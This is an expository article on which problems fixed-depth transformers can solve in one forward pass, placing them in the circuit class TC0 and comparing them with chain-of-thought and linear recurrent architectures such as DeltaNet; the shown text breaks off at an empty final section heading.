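# Circuit-complexity limits of fixed-depth transformers and how chain of thought extends them

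## Transformers, circuits and complexity classes

A transformer is the neural network architecture behind almost all current large language models. It passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the same however long the input is. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, classifies problems by the size and depth of the logical circuits that solve them. Since about 2020, theorists have used it to work out which problems a transformer can solve in one run through its layers, and which it can solve if it first writes a series of intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought. Under realistic assumptions, one run can do no more than a constant-depth circuit whose gates can count (the class TC0), while a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves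 in polynomial time.

### The decoder-only transformer

Text-generating models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are decoders. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a decoder's computation layer by layer. The input layer replaces the token at position i with a vector of d numbers. This vector is the sum of a word embedding, which depends on the token, and a positional encoding, which depends on i.

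Each layer then does two things. The first is attention. Fixed matrices turn every vector into a query q, a key k and a value v, and the score of position j as seen from position i is

s(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d_key,

where d_key is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, by dividing exp(s(i,j)) by the sum of exp(s(i,j′)) over all admissible positions j′. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output at position i is a weighted average of value vectors. In a decoder the admissible positions are i itself and the ones before it. A layer has several such attention heads, each with its own matrices, and adds up their results.

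The second part, a feedforward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant vector. Each part adds its output to its input. Practical models also rescale the vectors (layer normalization). Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this out of their definition and warn that it can change a model's power drastically, depending on how it is formalized.

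After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token, completing one forward pass. To generate text, the model appends the token to its input and runs again. To answer a yes-or-no question, it can instead output a probability, with at least one half meaning yes. Some theorems concern encoders, which differ mainly in that every position can attend to all others, including later ones.

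A transformer layer can process all positions in parallel, and only attention moves information between them. A computation that depends on one layer's results has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers is the number of sequential rounds of computation in a forward pass.

Softmax gives every position some weight, which complicates proofs, so many theorems concern hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. When several positions tie, unique hard attention picks one of them, such as the leftmost, while average hard attention divides the weight equally among them. Average hard attention is much more useful for counting. If every position has the same score, and the value is 1 at each token "1" and 0 elsewhere, the average is the fraction of 1s in the input, and comparing it with one half determines whether most tokens are 1s. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues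 (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, describe average hard attention as the low-temperature limit of softmax and cite work arguing that it realistically approximates what trained transformers do.

### A fixed model and a growing input

Complexity theory usually treats a problem as a set of strings, called a "language". Solving the problem means accepting the strings in the set and rejecting all others. If strings had a maximum length, every language would be finite, and a large enough lookup table could solve any of them. Easy and hard problems differ only when the length can grow. Theorists therefore fix a transformer's weights and number of layers and let the input length n grow without bound, just as one finite automaton processes strings of any length.

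Strobl and colleagues defend treating the input length n as unbounded, even though real models have a maximum. They argue that the maximum keeps rising (their example, GPT-4 Turbo, took 128,000 tokens) and that some of the theory seems to matter even at modest lengths.

Analyzing transformers on inputs of growing length requires choosing a numerical precision. With unlimited precision, a single number can hold any amount of information, so results that rely on it overstate what a network can do in practice. A fixed number of bits can understate it, because attending equally to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. The usual compromise is log precision, which allows each number O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n for large n. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions, and doubling the input length requires only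 one more bit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, defend the choice of log precision by comparison with GPT-3, which used 16- or 32-bit numbers and took up to 2,048 tokens of input. That is enough precision to identify a position in the input, but not to store a long input in one vector without loss. Hardware has a fixed number of bits, so assuming log precision slightly overstates the precision a model has. This is safe when proving limits, because whatever a log-precision transformer cannot do, a fixed-precision one cannot do either.

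### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit computes output bits from input bits. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) defines it as a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are either inputs or gates labeled AND, OR or NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates (some authors also count the inputs), its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its fan-in is the largest number of wires entering any gate. Since gates at the same level can work simultaneously, depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

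For example, a small circuit can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs x and y is 1. Two NOT gates compute NOT x and NOT y. One AND gate takes x and NOT y, another takes y and NOT x, and an OR gate takes the outputs of the two AND gates. If x is 1 and y is 0, the first AND gate outputs 1, so the circuit outputs 1. If x and y are both 1, both AND gates output 0, so the circuit outputs 0. The circuit has five gates, depth three and fan-in two.

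A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each n. PARITY, for example, is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Arora and Barak solve it with a binary tree that computes the parity of each half of the string recursively and combines the two results with XOR. For 8 bits, the tree has seven copies of the XOR circuit in three levels, with 35 gates in total and depth 9. For about a million bits (2^20), the depth is 60. With fan-in two, depth must grow with n because a gate at depth d can depend on at most 2^d inputs.

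With gates that can count, the circuit's depth no longer has to grow with the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in a second version, if at most k are. An AND of "at least k" and "at most k" tests for exactly k ones, and an OR of these tests over all odd k computes PARITY. This takes 13 gates for 8 bits and roughly 1.6 million gates for 2^20 (about a million) bits, with depth 3 in both cases. A majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, can replace any threshold gate because adding constant 0 or 1 inputs shifts the threshold.

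Constant depth alone does not limit which functions circuits can compute. With unbounded fan-in, any function of n bits has a shallow circuit with one AND gate for each accepted input and an OR gate over them all, though it may need about 2^n gates. Constant depth becomes a restriction when the size must also stay polynomial, that is, below n^c for some constant c. Polynomial size is a demanding requirement even with no limit on depth. Arora and Barak prove that for n of at least 100, almost all functions of n bits need fan-in-two circuits of size 2^n/(10n) or more.

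### The classes

Eight complexity classes recur in the theory of transformers. Three limit the depth of circuits, four limit the time or memory of a Turing machine (the standard formal model of a computer), and P/poly limits circuit size alone.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two n-bit numbers |
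| TC0 | The same, with majority (threshold) gates added | MAJORITY: are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth O(log n), gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a Boolean formula whose variables have values |
| L | O(log n) bits of working memory | Does a path join two points of an undirected graph? |
| NL | O(log n) bits of working memory on a nondeterministic machine | The same question when the edges are one-way |
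| P | Polynomial time | Computing the output of a given circuit on a given input |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Satisfiability (SAT): can some choice of values make a given formula true? |
| P/poly | Polynomial-size circuits, chosen separately for each input length | Any set of strings made up only of 1s |

A nondeterministic machine can branch at every step, and it accepts if at least one branch accepts. To check whether a path along one-way edges leads from one point to another, each branch follows one route and stores only its current point and the number of steps taken, which fits in logarithmic memory.

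All the classes except P/poly form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP

The sign ⊆ allows the two classes to be equal, and ⊊ rules this out. Most of the inclusions have short explanations. A circuit of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can count its input bits, so it can replace a threshold gate. A machine with O(log n) bits of memory can evaluate a logarithmic-depth circuit by walking through it and storing only the path to the current gate. Such a machine has only polynomially many possible states, so a polynomial-time search through them can determine whether it accepts, even when it branches.

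Only the first inclusion in the chain has been proved strict. Ajtai in 1983 and Furst, Saxe and Sipser in 1984 independently showed that AC0 does not contain PARITY, which the threshold circuit above computes at depth 3. AC0 does not contain MAJORITY either. Complexity theorists expect the remaining inclusions to be strict too, but no one has proved this for any of them.

### Uniform and non-uniform families

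The circuits in a circuit family can be completely unrelated from one input length to the next, so a family of very small circuits can recognize a language that no algorithm decides. If all computer programs are numbered, one such language is the set of strings of n ones for which program n eventually halts. No algorithm decides this language, because no algorithm decides which programs halt. But the circuit for length n can be the AND of all its inputs if program n halts, and the constant 0 if it does not. One of these two circuits is correct at each length, even though no algorithm can determine which one for every n. P/poly therefore contains undecidable languages, as do non-uniform AC0 and TC0.

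Uniform circuit families exclude such cases because one simple algorithm must produce the circuit for any given n. In a logspace-uniform family, the algorithm writes out the circuit using O(log n) bits of memory. DLOGTIME uniformity is stricter and requires an algorithm that handles queries about single gates and wires in O(log n) time. Arora and Barak show that logspace-uniform circuits of polynomial size solve exactly the problems in P, so P and P/poly differ only in uniformity. The circuit classes in the chain above are uniform.

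P/poly contains P, but whether it contains NP is an open question. The Karp–Lipton theorem shows that if every problem in NP had polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes built on top of NP, and theorists believe it has infinitely many distinct levels, so P/poly probably does not contain NP.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress uniformity for transformers because an upper bound in a non-uniform class cannot be compared directly with P or NP. Uniformity also matches trained models, which use one set of weights for all input lengths. Some constructions relax this by letting the positional encoding, the weights or even the vector size d depend on the input length n. Strobl and colleagues rank dependence in the weights or d as stronger than dependence in the positional encoding, since if the weights change with the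 maximum length, training would have to find a different model for each maximum.

### Reductions and completeness

A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns each input of A into an input of B with the same answer. Any method for solving B can then be used to solve A.

The standard reduction from circuits to formulas turns the question of whether some input makes a circuit output 1 into a satisfiability question. It gives each gate its own variable and adds clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. For a gate z that computes x AND y, three clauses suffice: (NOT z OR x), (NOT z OR y) and (z OR NOT x OR NOT y). A last clause requires the output gate to be 1. The XOR circuit above becomes a formula with 7 variables and 14 clauses, which is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1.

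A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. SAT is complete for NP, circuit evaluation for P, and Boolean formula evaluation for NC1. If a P-complete problem were in TC0, it would also be in L, and then all of P would be in L. So no P-complete problem is in TC0 unless L equals P.

The argument works only if the reduction is weak. A polynomial-time reduction could solve any problem in P by itself and pass on the answer, which would make almost every problem in P complete for P. For classes inside P, theorists use reductions computable in logarithmic memory, in AC0 or in logarithmic time.

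### Expressivity, training and the worst case

These results all concern expressivity, meaning what a model can compute with some setting of its weights. An upper bound on expressivity covers every possible setting, so more data or training cannot overcome it. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer in 2022 that recognizes PARITY, although Bhattamishra and colleagues had found in 2020 that transformers failed to learn it even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Strobl and colleagues, who list both results, treat expressivity as a prerequisite for learning.

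The classes also describe the worst case. A circuit family solves a problem only if it answers correctly on every input of every length. Errors on even a vanishing fraction of inputs disqualify it, though they may go unnoticed in ordinary use. For example, fewer than one in ten thousand of the graphs on 20 labeled points are disconnected, so a circuit that always outputs "connected" is correct on more than 99.99 percent of them. A problem can thus lie outside TC0 even if most of the inputs that arise in practice are easy.

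Similarly, Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their negative results apply once the input length n is large enough, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

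## Why one forward pass fits in a constant-depth threshold circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that every log-precision transformer has an equivalent family of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits. Earlier proofs covered narrower models and produced non-uniform circuits. Hao, Angluin and Frank placed transformers with unique hard attention in AC0, and Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith placed those with average hard attention in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers any attention function, including softmax, and produces uniform circuits.

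The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and connects these circuits in the same pattern as the layers. It uses lookup tables for operations on a fixed number of vectors and adders for the sums that attention takes over all n positions.

### A lookup table for every local operation

Each vector in the model has a fixed number of entries with O(log n) bits each, so the vector is a string of at most c log n bits for some constant c. Most operations in a forward pass act on only a few of these strings. The embedding depends on one token and its position, an attention score depends on two vectors, and the feedforward block depends on one position's vector and the outputs of the attention heads.

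Any function of c log n bits has a small circuit, as Hao and colleagues had observed. The circuit has an AND gate for each possible input value, shared by all output bits, and an OR gate for each output bit. With NOT gates to supply the negated inputs, its depth is 3. This design works for any function but is exponentially large in general. Here, the input has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible values, so a function with m output bits needs at most n^c + c log n + m gates. The five-gate XOR circuit is a small example. For n = 1,000, a 20-bit string has about a million possible values, or roughly n².

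The lookup table works for any function, so Merrill and Sabharwal do not need to analyze what an attention score or a feedforward block computes. They require only that each operation takes and returns O(log n) bits and uses O(log n) bits of working memory. Layer normalization also meets this requirement.

However, c can be enormous. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so its table would need 2^65,536 AND gates. Circuits that carry out the individual multiplications and additions are far smaller. The theorem describes how circuit size grows with n, but its construction gives no realistic estimate of that size for a particular model.

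### An adder for attention

Attention is the only step that needs threshold gates, because it combines information from all n positions, which together hold too many bits for a lookup table.

The threshold circuit for PARITY extends to adding n non-negative integers of c log n bits each. The total is a weighted count of the input bits, where a bit in the ones place counts once, a bit in the twos place twice, a bit in the fours place four times, and so on. A threshold gate can apply these weights by taking as many wires from each bit as its weight, which is at most n^c. For each possible total t, two threshold gates and an AND gate test for exactly t, as in the PARITY circuit. For each output bit, an OR gate then takes the AND gates for the totals that have a 1 in that place. To add 3, 1 and 2, for example, only the AND gate for t = 6 outputs 1, and the OR gates output 110, which is 6 in binary.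 The total is below n^(c+1), so the circuit has polynomial size, and its depth is 3.

Transformers use floating-point numbers of the form m · 2^e, where m is the mantissa and e is the exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal multiply all n numbers by the same power of two to make them integers, add the integers exactly, and round the total back to a floating-point number. An exponent with O(log n) bits can shift a number by polynomially many binary places, so the integers may have polynomially many bits, and the weighted count above would need exponentially many wires. Uniform TC0 circuits can still handle this case because, by a classical theorem, they can add n integers of n bits each. Let s be the constant depth of the resulting adder.

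### Stacking the layers

Let d now stand for the number of layers. The embedding of each token and its position takes one lookup table, of depth 3. Each layer then takes five steps, and the circuit carries out each step for all positions and all heads in parallel:

1. A lookup table computes the attention score for each pair of positions (depth 3). Merrill and Sabharwal count the exponential in softmax as part of the score.
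2. An adder computes the sum of the scores at each position, which attention uses to normalize them (depth s).
3. A lookup table divides each score by this sum and multiplies the result by the corresponding vector (depth 3).
4. An adder sums the n weighted vectors (depth s).
5. A lookup table combines the heads and applies the rest of the layer, including the feedforward block (depth 3).

A layer therefore adds 9 + 2s to the depth, and the whole circuit has depth

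3 + (9 + 2s)d.

With 100 layers, the circuit's depth is 903 + 200s for any input length. Its size stays polynomial because each of the n² pairs of positions needs a polynomial-size table, and the numbers of heads and layers are fixed.

The argument fails if the number of layers grows with n. With log n layers, the formula gives a depth proportional to log n, so the circuits are no longer in TC0. Depth also grows when a model generates tokens and takes them as input. Each new token requires another forward pass that depends on the previous one, so t tokens multiply the depth by about t. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore exclude decoders that condition on their own output. The argument also requires limited precision, because a table for p-bit strings has 2^p rows, which is polynomial in n only if p is O(log n).

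### Making the circuits uniform

The argument so far shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each n. To get a uniform family, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a Turing machine that writes out the circuit for length n using O(log n) bits of memory. To print a lookup table, the machine runs a binary counter through all n^c possible strings and prints an AND gate for each. For each output bit, it runs through the strings again, computes the function on each one, and connects the AND gates for the strings where that bit is 1. Computing the function here relies on the assumption that every operation needs only O(log n) memory.

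The machine cannot store the whole circuit it has printed, so it must calculate where each earlier result is. It therefore pads circuits of the same type with unused gates until they are the same size. A formula then gives the position of any output gate, and the machine needs to store only a few counters, such as the current layer and position.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) strengthens this to DLOGTIME uniformity, which requires an algorithm to answer queries about single gates and wires in O(log n) time. Merrill and Sabharwal assign each component of the transformer a block of gates, and all blocks have the same size, a power of two. If blocks have 1,024 gates, then gate 5,000 is number 904 in block 4, counting from zero, because 5,000 = 4 × 1,024 + 904. In binary, the last ten digits give the place within the block and the remaining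 digits give the block, so the algorithm can split the number to find both, then look up the gate's type in the description of that component.

Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 contains exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with majority, or FO(M). This logic describes strings using the usual quantifiers "for all positions" and "there is a position", plus "for at least half of all positions". Its formulas can also compare positions and read the binary digits of a position's number. For example, FO(M) can define the strings of a's followed by equally many b's by requiring that at least half of the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. The first two conditions together force the counts to be equal.

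Every log-precision transformer classifier therefore has an equivalent FO(M) sentence that works for inputs of all lengths. Integer division is complete for the class of problems FO(M) can express, so for any transformer and any input, first-order formulas define two integers such that the transformer's answer is a particular bit of their quotient.

### Counting and precision

Uniform attention shows why precision matters. Over a string of n bits, it can output k/n, the fraction of bits that are ones. Since k can be any integer from 0 to n, the output has n + 1 possible values. A p-bit number can take at most 2^p values, so preserving the exact count takes at least log2(n+1) bits. For n = 1,000, there are 1,001 possible fractions, and 10 bits are just enough to tell them apart. This requirement grows like log n, so log precision can meet it.

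With a constant number of bits, a model can distinguish counts only up to a fixed limit. When all attention scores are 0, each position adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, the running total stops at 256 if the model rounds after every addition, because 257 needs nine digits and rounds back to 256.

Circuits without threshold gates can also count up to a fixed limit. To test whether at least three of n bits are 1, a circuit can use one AND gate for every set of three positions and an OR gate over all of them, which takes about n³/6 gates. For any fixed limit K, the same design needs at most roughly n^K gates, which is polynomial in n, and its depth does not depend on n. The adders in the proof therefore don't need threshold gates in this example, so the circuit is in AC0. A complete proof must also handle unequal scores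 and negative values. Kolaitis and Sengupta list AC0 as the bound for softmax and average hard attention with constant precision, citing Li and colleagues among others.

This result depends on when the rounding happens. Li and colleagues argue for rounding after each addition. A model that instead added all n values exactly and rounded only the total could compute majority. If each 1 contributed +1 and each 0 contributed −1, the sign of the total would give the majority, and even a number with very few bits can store a sign. Strobl and colleagues list the effect of such rounding decisions on expressivity as a subject for further research.

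Fixed precision also limits how widely a model can spread its attention, because very small weights round to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with p bits at most 2^(2^p) weights can be above zero, and that uniform weights all become zero once p is below log log n. By their formulas, the longest input that allows uniform attention is 2^134 tokens for bfloat16, 2^26 (about 67 million) for the standard 16-bit format, and only about 2,048 for an 8-bit format. They infer that 8-bit language models would generalize poorly to long inputs. Keeping weights above zero is still easier than counting exactly. A bfloat16 model can spread its attention over far more than 256 tokens, even though the format cannot represent every count above 256.

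### Much higher precision

The proof for log precision left open whether transformers as defined on paper, with real numbers, could compute functions outside TC⁰. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰*, shows that softmax transformers remain in TC⁰ with any polynomial number of bits of precision, such as n² or n¹⁰. The same is true of average hard attention transformers without rounding, provided that the weights are rational, the position encodings have polynomially many bits and the model has no layer normalization.

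A lookup table for n-bit strings would need 2^n rows, so Chiang instead builds a circuit for each arithmetic operation. The main tool is a 2002 theorem of Hesse, Allender and Barrington that uniform TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers of n bits each. A circuit can therefore put n fractions over a common denominator and add them. For softmax, the circuit approximates the exponential function by its power series, 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + ..., using polynomially many terms to reach the required accuracy. It computes these terms in parallel and then adds them.

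Adding floating-point numbers also requires a new method. An n-bit exponent can shift a number by exponentially many places, so converting every number to an integer would take exponentially many bits. Chiang groups the numbers into blocks with similar exponents and adds each block separately. The gaps between blocks are so wide that the block with the largest sum determines the rounded total unless that sum lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next block's sum determines which way to round.

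This proof also depends on the number of layers being fixed. With average hard attention and exact fractions, each layer can multiply the number of bits in each value by about n. After d layers, the values can have on the order of n^d times as many bits as the position encodings, which is polynomial only because d is constant.

Chiang's third version of the theorem makes no assumption about how the model rounds intermediate results, and requires only that the final output be within 2^(−q(n)) of the exact value, for some polynomial q. An exact softmax transformer is therefore also in TC0 if its outputs for "yes" and "no" stay at least that far from the decision boundary. The theorem does not cover exact transformers whose outputs come closer to the boundary.

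### How the bound depends on the assumptions

| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Shown by | Resemblance to deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any rational numbers | AC0 | Hao and colleagues | Low: deployed models use softmax |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0, with rounding after every addition | Li and colleagues | Matches the number formats, but the limit appears only on inputs too long for the format |
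| Softmax | O(log n) bits | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal | Closest at the input lengths in use |
| Average hard | Exact, without layer normalization | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Chiang | An idealization of trained attention |
| Softmax | Polynomially many bits | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Chiang | Far more precise than any hardware |

Deployed models use softmax attention and fixed-size number formats, so strictly speaking they belong in the constant-precision row. That row describes what happens as n grows without bound while the format stays the same. Log precision better describes a model whose inputs are short enough for its number format to represent the relevant counts. Readers who doubt that log precision is realistic can rely on Chiang's results, which allow far more precision than any actual hardware uses.

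The AC0 bound for unique hard attention is not exact, because Barceló and colleagues found problems in AC0 that no such transformer solves. For the TC0 bound, Merrill and Sabharwal prove a partial converse. A transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains the circuit's description and input. It uses two layers for each level of gates. In the first, the tokens that describe a gate's incoming wires look up the values on those wires. In the second, the gate's token averages these values to get the fraction of the gate's inputs that are 1, then compares this fraction with the gate's threshold.

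Without such a description in the prompt, a transformer may be able to do less. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer. However, padding the input with polynomially many blank tokens makes the TC0 bound exact.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the TC0 limit to parallelism. Processing all positions at once makes training on very large datasets practical but also keeps the computation shallow. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer has similar limitations. If so, any model trained at massive scale would probably have them, because such training relies on parallelism. They also mention that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a model can represent, but say they have no evidence for this.

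The main challenge to the conjecture comes from linear recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates a state after each one. In older, nonlinear versions, the new state is a nonlinear function of the previous state and the current token, so each update generally has to wait for the one before. A linear recurrent network updates its state S by the rule

S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + b_t,

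where the matrix A_t and the term b_t depend only on the layer's input at position t. Leaving out b_t for simplicity, the state after eight tokens is the product A_8 A_7 ⋯ A_1 applied to the initial state. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so hardware can multiply neighboring pairs of matrices, then pairs of the results, and finish in three rounds instead of eight. For n tokens this takes about log n rounds, and the method also works with the b_t terms.

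The matrices determine what such a network can compute. With diagonal matrices, as in the Mamba architecture, it stays in TC0. DeltaNet uses A_t = I − β k kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the unit vector k and the number β both depend on the token. This matrix multiplies the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β, which is −1 when β = 2. A network can therefore track PARITY by flipping a sign at every 1 in the input. With the same β and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two entries of the state. A series of swaps can rearrange a list, and tracking the rearrangements of five objects is an NC1-complete problem, which is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1.

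If β stays between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − β is never negative, so the network can't flip signs or swap entries this way. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) cites earlier work by Grazzi and colleagues showing that factors between −1 and 1 allow PARITY and the composition of permutations, while factors between 0 and 1 limit how well a network can track a changing state.

According to Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, the extra power reduces parallelism very little. They prove that all linear recurrent networks stay within PNC1, a class between NC1 and L. Each problem in PNC1 can be solved by arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth, whose gates add, subtract and multiply numbers. The answer is yes if the final number is positive. DeltaNet and a related architecture, RWKV-7, can solve PNC1-complete problems. Circuits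 of ordinary two-input gates can solve any problem in PNC1 with depth O(log n · log* n), where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. The researchers estimate that for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, this makes the computation about three times as deep as for NC1.

A linear recurrent network can be nearly as parallel as a transformer because a transformer also needs logarithmic depth once two-input gates replace its threshold gates. If TC0 and NC1 differ, some problems outside TC0 still take only logarithmic depth, and an architecture can solve them with little or no loss of parallelism.

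The strict form of the conjecture, which makes TC0 the limit for every equally parallel architecture, therefore fails if TC0 differs from NC1 and a small overhead is acceptable. The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which more expressive power still seems to require more sequential computation, though the classes involved might turn out to be equal. Nonlinear recurrent networks with log precision can solve L-complete problems, for which the best known general circuits have depth on the order of log² n. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues compare this with depth proportional to log n. For 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20, while log² n is 256 to 400. With polynomial precision, nonlinear recurrent networks can even solve P-complete problems.

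The paper also reports experiments with small models trained on synthetic tasks, and the results matched the theory. Only nonlinear networks did well on an L-complete graph connectivity task. Both nonlinear networks and linear ones of the DeltaNet type learned to multiply a long series of matrices, which is a PNC1-complete task, while transformers and Mamba did not.

Linear recurrence also works at larger scale. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a variant that lets the state decay, and the fourth uses attention. They extended the range of β to permit negative factors. In early benchmarks, the model trained slightly faster than Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, and matched its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. This gain does not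 show that the model benefited from leaving TC0, because MMLU does not specifically test state tracking. The hybrid models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 also use this kind of recurrence but do not permit negative factors.

The *Olmo Hybrid* paper also argues that combining attention with recurrence can solve problems related to code execution that neither can solve alone. Part of this separation rests on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives lower bounds for standard attention that need no such conjecture, for models that may write intermediate tokens. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to nonlinear recurrence, proposing a recurrent network with a matrix as its state for large-scale language modeling, and cites the TC0 limit on transformers as a motivation. The paper describes tracking permutations of five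 objects as strictly beyond transformers, which is true only if TC0 differs from NC1.

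## Which problems lie beyond one forward pass, and how firmly this is known

In one forward pass, a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights. A problem is usually placed outside TC0 because it is complete for a larger class, such as NC1. TC0 circuits can carry out the simple reductions that define completeness, so if TC0 contained a single NC1-complete problem, it would contain all of NC1. No one has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, so the exclusion of NC1-complete problems is conditional, as are all the best-known exclusions. The unconditional ones concern much harder problems, restricted kinds of attention, or models with too few layers for a particular task.

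### Complete problems and the conjectures they need

| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 unless |
|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Directed graph connectivity; 2-SAT | NL | TC0 = NL |
| Linear equations modulo 2 | ⊕L | TC0 = ⊕L |
| Circuit evaluation; Horn satisfiability; linear equations with non-negative solutions; context-free recognition | P | TC0 = P |
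| Satisfiability (SAT) | NP | TC0 = NP |

Most of the P-complete and NP-complete entries come from Merrill and Sabharwal. In Horn satisfiability, every clause has at most one unnegated variable, so clauses amount to rules such as "if a and b, then c". In context-free recognition, the input is a grammar and a string, and the problem is to decide whether the grammar generates the string.

Merrill and Sabharwal describe solving the linear equations Ax = b as P-complete. This is correct if the entries of x must be non-negative, which makes the problem equivalent to linear programming. Without that requirement, circuits of depth O(log² n) can solve the equations, so the problem is probably not P-complete.

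*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) adds 2-SAT, in which every clause has two literals, and linear equations modulo 2. Solving such equations is complete for ⊕L, which resembles NL except that the machine accepts if an odd number of its branches accept.

The strongest of these conjectures is that TC0 differs from NC1. Because NC1 lies inside all the other classes in the table, a proof of this conjecture would establish every exclusion at once. The exclusion of SAT needs the weakest assumption, which would follow from any of the other conjectures and also from P ≠ NP, since TC0 lies inside P.

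Peng and colleagues state their results in terms of L instead of TC0, which allows a much shorter proof. A program can compute any number in a layer's output with a few nested loops over positions and vector entries. It stores only the loop counters and partial results, which take O(log n) bits. For the next layer, it recomputes the earlier vectors whenever it needs them. With a fixed number of layers, the memory stays logarithmic, although each layer multiplies the running time. One forward pass is therefore in L, so it cannot solve directed connectivity unless L equals NL.

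The TC0 bound is tighter than the logarithmic-memory bound, and the permutation problem illustrates the difference. A machine with logarithmic memory can solve the problem by storing the current arrangement of the five objects and updating it after each move.

### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and each input token is a move that rearranges them. Let s swap the first two cups, and let r move the first cup to the end. The moves s, r, s turn ABCDE into BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. The moves s, s, r turn it into BACDE, then back into ABCDE, then BCDEA. Both sequences contain two swaps and one rotation but end in different arrangements, so counting the moves is not enough to determine the final order. The word problem for S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, is to decide whether a sequence of moves restores the original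 order.

A circuit can combine neighboring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as with the matrix products in a linear recurrent network. Each combination is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 entries. A million moves take 20 rounds. This puts the problem in NC1, but the number of rounds still grows with log n.

For fewer cups, counting gives a constant-depth shortcut. With two cups, the only move is a swap, so the problem is PARITY. With three cups, every move is a rotation, a flip or both, and each flip reverses the direction of all later rotations. A threshold circuit can first determine, for every position in parallel, whether an even or odd number of flips came before it. It then adds up the rotations, counting each as positive or negative accordingly, and takes the total modulo 3. Four cups require more stages of the same kind.

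This method fails with five cups, because the 60 rearrangements made of an even number of swaps form a group that can't be broken down into stages of counting. Any other shortcut would be surprising, because Barrington proved in the 1980s that moves on five objects can imitate logic gates.

Let γ be the permutation that sends 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let δ be the one that sends 1→3→5→4→2→1. Applying γ, then δ, then the inverse of γ, then the inverse of δ sends 1→3→2→5→4→1. If either γ or δ is left out along with its inverse, the remaining two permutations cancel. We can therefore compute x AND y by including γ and its inverse only if x is 1, and δ and its inverse only if y is 1. The sequence then changes the arrangement exactly when both bits are 1. An additional fixed permutation can implement NOT.

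Nesting this construction turns a circuit of depth d with two-input gates into a sequence of about 4^d moves. If d is c log2 n, the sequence has about n^(2c) moves, which is polynomial in n. So a constant-depth threshold circuit for five cups would yield one for every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of any Boolean formula. No one has found such a circuit or proved that none exists.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) applies the same result to questions that require k successive lookups, using the 60 even rearrangements of five items as the relations. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough for every k, but the argument does not determine how fast the number of layers must grow with k.

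### How little has a proof

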